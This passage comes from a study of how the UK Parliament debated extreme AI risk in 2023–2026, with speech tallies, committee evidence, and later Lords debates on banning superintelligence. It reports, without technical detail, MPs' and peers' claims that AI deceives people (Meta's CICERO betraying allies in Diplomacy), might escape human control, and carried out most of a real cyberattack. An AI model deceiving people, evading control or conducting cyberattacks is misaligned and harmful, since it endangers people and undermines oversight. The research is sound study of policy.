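Donelan, back from leave, reported to the Commons a week after the summit. She described one agreement signed by 28 countries and the European Union, and another that governments would test new models before release. She said ministers could not ignore the many experts who warned of "risks of humans losing control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

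She spoke of losing control, the danger that Cohen and Fairfax had described, though she did not say "existential" or "extinction". Her sentence was more direct than anything in her foreword to the White Paper, and she did not repeat Sunak's reminder that some experts thought this loss of control would never happen.

Twelve MPs asked questions. Matt Rodda, Stephen Doughty and Deidre Brock each raised two of these subjects, so they are counted twice in the table.

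| Subject | Number of MPs | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation or regulation | 6 | Rodda, Clark, Stone, Evans, Doughty, Brock |
| Who had been invited to the summit | 3 | Thomson, Brennan, Brock |
| Extreme risk | 2 | Rodda, Doughty |
| Jobs | 1 | Blackman |
| Elections | 0 | None |
| Other subjects only | 3 | Fletcher on cyber defence, Everitt on Milton Keynes, Hanvey on medical testing |

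Both MPs who raised extreme risk were worried about weapons rather than people losing control of AI. Rodda, who spoke for Labour, read out Sunak's warning of 26 October about chemical and biological weapons, terrorists and criminals, but stopped just before the sentence about humanity losing control. Doughty, a Labour backbencher, asked whether the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were using AI in warfare, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Donelan told him that AI could amplify existing dangers and that the government was working on this at home and abroad.

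Only Labour's Kevin Brennan said "existential", and he was talking about the future of the creative industries, which he complained the government had left out of the summit. Richard Thomson and Brock, both of the Scottish National Party, made the same complaint on behalf of the devolved governments, and Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter. Donelan had spent part of her statement defending the invitation to China, but none of the twelve objected to it.

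Bob Blackman, the only MP to ask about jobs, was hopeful about them. He said new technology had always brought fears of unemployment, and asked Donelan to explain what the average person would gain.

Rodda pointed out that the King's Speech had included a bill on London's pedicabs but not one on frontier AI. He said that all the companies' commitments were voluntary, and asked how the government would compel a new company to join and what would happen if an existing one stopped cooperating. Matt Clifford had admitted to the Science Committee the day before that the companies could withdraw. Donelan called the testing agreement "monumental" and said that existing regulators already had principles to work to, but she did not say how the government could compel companies to take part.

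She argued that a bill would take about a year, whereas the next models would arrive within six months. That is a good reason to make a voluntary agreement first, but ministers could have prepared a bill at the same time. On her estimate of a year, a bill introduced that month could have become law by the end of 2024, in time for the generation of models after the next one.

Clark asked Donelan to reconsider before the general election. He reminded her that the King's Speech had also left out the legal duty on regulators envisaged in the White Paper. Donelan accepted that "we will eventually have to legislate", but said that the government first needed to understand the risks properly. In March she had mostly been worried about burdening businesses. In November she still wanted to wait, but gave the seriousness and novelty of the danger as her reasons.

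Within a week Bhatti, who had asked Sunak about guardrails in September, was answering such questions as a minister. On 15 November he told the Commons that the summit had focused on "frontier risks" and promised a "pragmatic, proportionate and contextual approach", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023).

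## Testing whether Parliament led, followed or resisted

Parliament may have led, followed or resisted ministers on extreme AI risk in 2023. If it led, members raised the danger and ministers responded. If it followed, members discussed what ministers had already raised. If it resisted, members opposed ministers because they thought ministers were either exaggerating the danger or doing too little about it.

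The hypotheses make different predictions on four points.

| Test | Parliament led | Parliament followed | Parliament resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Members spoke of existential risk before ministers | Ministers spoke of it first | Members disputed the language, or used it to attack the policy |
| Agenda | Inquiries and debates came before ministers' announcements | Debates came after the announcements and dealt with them | Members pressed for other subjects or stronger action |
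| Authority | Ministers cited members or committee evidence | Members cited ministers | Members cited experts against ministers |
| Decisions | Ministers changed a policy because members asked | Members endorsed what ministers had already decided | Members objected, and ministers either held out or gave way |

### Who used the language first

Michael Cohen and Maike Osborne warned the Science Committee about human extinction in January 2023, two months before the White Paper mentioned existential risk. But they were academics giving evidence, and the MPs who questioned them were mostly sceptical. Ministers had also touched on the subject much earlier, in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, which said the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI not aligned with human aims.

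MPs who spoke to journalists that spring were mostly reacting to the news. David Davis, a Conservative MP and former minister, said in early May that AI, like nuclear power, could be very beneficial or very dangerous. He asked how ministers could understand the technology when Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, said he did not fully understand it. PoliticsHome's *MPs Warn Against "Sleepwalking" Into AI Danger Without Rapid Regulation* uses the phrase "existential risk" to describe Hinton's worry, not Davis's.

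Robert Buckland, a former Justice Secretary, gave that article its headline. He wanted the Prime Minister to take charge of AI regulation, but his main example was a machine making the final decision in a court case. Kevin Brennan worried about musicians. About three weeks before Downing Street referred to existential threats, these MPs were asking for rules, but none of them told PoliticsHome that AI might end humanity.

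The order of events makes it less likely that members alerted ministers to the danger. But it does not show that members learned of it from ministers, since Davis clearly got his concern from Hinton.

### Who put it on the agenda

Parliament mostly followed the government on the summit. By the time of the Commons debate on 29 June, ministers had funded a taskforce, appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it and announced the summit. Excluding ministers, three of the eight MPs who spoke mentioned the summit, as did eight of the 27 peers who spoke in the Lords. Among the MPs, Matt Warman hoped they would be invited. Some peers asked when it would take place or what part civil society would play.

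Members did secure the time for both debates themselves, Warman by applying for it and the Crossbenchers by choosing the topic for theirs. Lord Ravensdale was trying to lead, at least on policy. He told the House that he had picked the moment because ministers seemed to be rethinking their strategy, and that he hoped peers would "help inform forthcoming government responses", according to Parallel Parliament.

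Davis interrupted Greg Clark in the Commons to say that a global effort without China would be futile (Streetguide). Clark agreed that the aim should be a global consensus, and pointed out that countries had managed to agree that human cloning was wrong. The government later invited China, but this is weak evidence that Davis changed anyone's mind, because Viscount Camrose had already told the Lords that he did not envisage excluding it.

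### Whose authority members cited

None of the 27 peers cited the Prime Minister as a reason to believe in the danger, as some would be expected to if members had taken their fears from ministers. Lord Clement-Jones mentioned that Rishi Sunak talked about existential risk, but only to complain that Sunak was inconsistent.

Peers cited people outside government instead. Lord Fairfax, Viscount Chandos and Lord Giddens all named Hinton, although Giddens did so to disagree with him. Lord Skidelsky described the letter calling for a pause, and Clement-Jones contrasted it with a letter from that month in which a thousand technologists called AI a force for good. Lord St John took his figures from a podcast.

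People outside Parliament also supplied remedies. Five peers referred to a June report by Tony Blair and William Hague that proposed a national laboratory for AI. Ravensdale said the research body he wanted was similar in some respects.

Neither House appears to have used Parliament's own evidence on extinction in debate. Cohen and Osborne had told Clark's committee how AI might kill everyone, in more detail than anyone gave in the Lords debate, but no peer mentioned them. In the Commons, Clark cited the committee's evidence on prostate cancer scans and personalised teaching but not theirs.

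Ministers cited the same outsiders. Camrose ended his July speech by noting "stark warnings from AI pioneers", and Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in October. Members and ministers may therefore both have been responding to scientists and technology companies, a possibility that none of the three hypotheses covers. If so, the order in which they spoke doesn't show that one group followed the other.

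### Whether any ministerial decision changed

Ministers turned down the main requests that members made in 2023. The King's Speech included neither the AI bill that Ravensdale and the Science Committee wanted nor the legal duty on regulators. The summit focused on frontier AI rather than the committee's twelve challenges.

The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced in October, looks more like a concession. In July, Ravensdale had asked for a national body that would do research on AI alongside regulation. But the institute grew out of the taskforce, which was already funded by then. Ravensdale had also warned that folding the work into a government department was "simply not going to work", but ministers put the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

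Ministers did change course on another AI question, withdrawing a plan to let developers copy books, music and other works to train AI for any purpose without the owners' permission. The Earl of Devon told the Lords that an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on intellectual property had taken up the matter urgently, and that "sense and the APPG prevailed". Camrose confirmed in his reply to the July debate that copying a work to extract its data infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception allows it.

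Devon belonged to the group, and the music and publishing industries had also lobbied, so his account may give members too much credit. Still, the copyright case suggests why members had less effect on extreme risk. On copyright, they opposed a definite proposal that would have cost identifiable people money, and ministers could satisfy them by doing nothing. To satisfy them on extreme risk, ministers would have had to write a new law.

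The government came closest to changing its position in November, when Michelle Donelan admitted under questioning from MPs that ministers would eventually have to legislate. She did not commit to a date or a bill.

### A tally of the two main debates

The record of decisions does not show how many members shared the fear of extinction and how many resisted it. A count of the speeches gives a rough answer, using these rules:

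1. Each speaker gets one code, based only on what they said in that debate.
2. The subject is a danger from AI to humanity or civilisation as a whole. Lost jobs, biased software and particular weapons do not count.
3. A speaker who treats that danger as a real concern is "serious", even if they mention it only briefly.
4. A speaker who calls it mistaken, exaggerated or a distraction is "doubtful".
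5. A speaker who does some of both is "mixed", and anyone else is "silent".
6. Reporting another person's fear does not count unless the speaker endorses or disputes it.
7. Ministers are left out, because the question is how members compared with them.

| Group | Serious | Mixed | Doubtful | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords: Crossbenchers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Lords: Labour | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
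| Lords: Conservatives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lords: Liberal Democrat and bishop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All Lords | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 27 |
| All Commons | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The six peers coded as serious are Ravensdale, Fairfax, Chandos, Watson, Browne and Bilimoria. Stowell, Giddens and St John are coded as doubtful, and Rees and Skidelsky as mixed. In the Commons, Alex Davies-Jones is coded as serious because she said that existential risks needed careful handling, although she did not argue that AI might cause extinction. Clark and Robin Millar are coded as doubtful.

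Camrose would have counted as serious, because he said the government should consider the possibility of superintelligence endangering humanity, and the other minister, Paul Scully, as silent.

Several of these judgements could go the other way.

| Member | What they said | Code | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne | AI is "a potentially existential risk", like climate change | Serious | Silent |
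| Bilimoria | The existential risk is "frightening, to say the least" | Serious | Silent |
| Davies-Jones | Risks "from the immediate to the existential" need care | Serious | Silent |
| Bishop of Oxford | Humanity is "rightly afraid" that technology could become a means of self-destruction | Silent | Serious |
| Chartres | AI is as momentous as the start of the nuclear age, and our ability to control it lags far behind | Silent | Serious |
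| Clement-Jones | Asked whether the country should regulate before AGI arrives | Silent | Serious |
| Bassam | Great minds warn that AI's downsides "may become unmanageable" | Silent | Serious |
| Gideon | Safeguards become implausible once AI is "beyond our control" | Silent | Serious |
| Skidelsky | Doubted the "repentant Frankensteins" but wanted to prevent "uncontrollable consequences" | Mixed | Doubtful |
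| Devon | Much of the public debate is "sensationalist" | Silent | Doubtful |
| Holmes | People should step over "overly described fears" | Silent | Doubtful |
| Warman | People see a threat in "hyperbolic headlines" | Silent | Doubtful |
| Clark | Much talk of catastrophe is speculative, but there are "important threats" | Doubtful | Mixed |

Devon and Holmes complained about exaggeration in general but did not say that people exaggerated the risk of extinction. A looser reading would count them and Skidelsky as doubtful, leaving six peers on each side.

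Depending on how borderline cases are classified, between four and ten of the 27 peers took the risk seriously, and between three and six doubted it. At least ten said nothing about it. In the Commons, at most two members took the risk seriously, and between one and three doubted it. Most members therefore neither took up the language of extinction nor resisted it.

A computer search for the word "existential" would have produced a different result. Nine of the 27 peers used it, but only five of them are in the serious group. Giddens and St John used it to disagree, Clement-Jones used it to describe Sunak's views, and Lord Holmes called AI "such an existential issue" while asking for more public debate. The search would also have missed Lord Watson, who thought AI could destroy us but did not use the word. A scholar who counted the word across thousands of speeches would need to read a sample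 of them before treating the total as a measure of fear.

### Commons and Lords, party members and Crossbenchers

The Lords seem to have taken extinction more seriously than the Commons. Four of the 27 peers gave some reason or authority for thinking the danger real, and none of the eight MPs did. But eight MPs are too few to prove much. If each had been as likely as a peer to make such a case, there would still have been a 28% chance that none did.

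The two debates also opened differently. Ravensdale's motion mentioned "associated risks", and he raised existential risk in his first few sentences. Warman's motion mentioned only artificial intelligence, and he began with hospital scans, recruitment and school essays. MPs might have said more about extinction if their debate had opened the way Ravensdale's did.

Lord Bassam noticed that Crossbenchers gave an unusual share of the speeches in the Lords. He said that they "far outnumber" members with a party label, though the difference was only 15 to 12, and thanked them for their independence and expertise. Readers might expect these independent experts to be the ones who worried about extinction.

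The tally does not support this. Two of the 15 Crossbenchers were coded as serious, compared with four of the 11 party members other than the minister. Crossbenchers were more likely to speak about their own fields, such as Lord Kakkar on hospitals, Lord Houghton on the armed forces and Viscount Colville on journalism. But the difference in serious codes could easily be chance. If the six codes were assigned at random among these 26 peers, party members would receive four or more about 18% of the time.

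These calculations treat the speakers as a random sample, but the speakers volunteered, and people with strong views or professional interests are more likely to volunteer. The speakers also made up less than 4% of the House of Lords and just over 1% of the Commons. The tally therefore cannot show what most members of either House believed.

Speakers counted as silent in the tally may still have taken the risk seriously. Lord Harries is counted as silent because he spent his July speech on misinformation and the taskforce's duties, but four weeks earlier he had asked ministers whether advanced AI needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

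### The Westminster Hall debate of December 2025

If members talked about extreme risk only because ministers did, they should have lost interest when ministers stopped. The period after February 2025 provides another test, because Labour ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where members cannot vote. According to Hansard (2025), he sorted AI's effects into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". He said that companies were racing to build systems more capable than any person and using AI to speed up the work, and that AI had already deceived people in tests. He thought that if this continued without restraint, people might lose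 control of a superintelligence and die out.

His evidence was mixed. He cited CICERO, an AI built by Meta that learned to betray its allies in the board game *Diplomacy*. Deception is normal in that game, so CICERO shows that an AI can learn to mislead people when that helps it win, but not that it would try to escape their control. He also quoted Hinton as putting the existential threat above 50%. Hinton had gone on to say that 10% to 20% was more plausible once he took into account the views of colleagues who thought the danger was smaller.

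Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, asked for a global ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under democratic control. He wanted Britain to use the convening power it had shown in 2023 to bring the United States and China together. He thought the later summits had put economic growth first.

Under the rules used for 2023, Mohamed and Lake clearly count as serious, out of 15 speakers other than the minister. Four more came close:

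- Ayoub Khan said that few things posed a greater risk to society than AGI.
- Sarah Russell was worried that the military was using systems nobody fully understood.
- Neil Duncan-Jordan objected that a handful of companies were deciding humanity's future.
- Shockat Adam ended his call for stronger safeguards with the words "Humanity depends on it."

Unlike Clark and Millar in 2023, nobody called the danger exaggerated. The strongest objection came from Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, who thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. He was disputing the remedy, and even a country that fears superintelligence could doubt that its rivals would honour a ban.

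The change does not show that individual MPs had become more worried, because none of the 15 had spoken in the debate of June 2023, and ten had first entered the Commons at the 2024 election. The only person who took part in both debates was Dawn Butler, who was in the chair.

Members did challenge ministers for moving away from earlier positions. Adam said the institute's new remit created a false sense of security, though he was mainly worried that it would neglect bias and freedom of expression. He reminded ministers that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked whether the AI bill would require companies to have their most powerful models evaluated in advance. Spencer complained that Labour had promised binding rules in its manifesto and then kept delaying them.

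Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that most AI was best regulated at the point of use. He would not predict when a bill might come. He did not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence", although Mohamed had spent much of his speech on all three. In July 2023, when ministers had the summit to promote, Camrose had at least named the existential risks that Fairfax raised.

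### The Lords and superintelligence in early 2026

Peers took up the subject at least five times in the first five weeks of 2026. On 8 January Fairfax led a short debate on how ministers would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". According to the House of Lords Library briefing, he based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. In 2023 he had relied on scientists, whose predictions a minister could call disputed. A minister would find it harder to dismiss the government's own security service, although the warning concerned "potential future risks" and included no probability.

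Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). He listed extinction among its risks, as he had in 2023, and feared there might be only about five years left to act (Hansard, 2026).

Two weeks later Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked whether the country was ready for rapidly advancing AI. Lord Leong, answering for the government, began with its plan for AI opportunities and then turned to the AI Security Institute (Hansard (2026)).

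Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about superintelligence on 26 January 2026. The minister answered that people still disagreed about what it was and whether anyone could build it, and that the institute would look for possible routes towards it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later Hunt led a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing it (Hansard, 2026). This was a much more drastic request than any peer had made in the July 2023 debate, when Skidelsky and St John both thought a pause unworkable.

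Hunt cited Mary Warnock's work on embryo research as a model. Clement-Jones was pleased, but said his own committee had recommended that approach eight years earlier and nobody had followed it (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, began her reply with AI's benefits for science, public services and growth. She rejected the call for a moratorium, arguing that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a world leader in developing and using AI (Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026)).

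Lloyd's argument works for some dangers, because a country with skilled engineers and its own companies can test foreign models, defend its networks and influence international rules. But the argument does not resolve Hunt's worry, since British expertise would not help much if a laboratory elsewhere lost control of a superintelligence. A moratorium that other countries ignored would not help either, so both sides needed to explain how Britain could influence laboratories abroad.

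Baroness Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive. Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Hansard (2026)). The next speaker thanked him for indicating that it was expected within "the next couple of years" (Hansard). Leong had not said that the government expected it or that it would come so soon.

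These peers were not following ministers, who were talking mostly about growth, but they did have help from outside Parliament. Hunt thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for supporting him. So did Baroness Foster, the former First Minister of Northern Ireland, who took the second debate within a month as a sign of growing concern (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Mohamed had thanked two members of a similar group, PauseAI, which had also sent MPs a briefing. Because campaigners helped several of the speakers, these debates are weaker evidence of a general change of mind than they would be if members had each thought of them independently.

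Such help is normal, and it does not make the arguments wrong. In 2023 the Trades Union Congress supplied Baroness Primarolo with her examples of workplace surveillance, and a young Cambridge researcher helped Fairfax. Some members also held the view strongly enough to argue for it outside the chamber. A former Defence Secretary who was retiring from the Lords wrote for RUSI, a defence think tank, that superintelligence was a threat on the scale of nuclear war and that Britain should seek to prohibit it.

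Members in 2026 had also seen an AI carry out most of the work in a real cyberattack, which nobody had seen in 2023. They might have returned to the subject for that reason even if no campaigner had written to them.

Leong told the Lords on 3 February 2026 that the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)).
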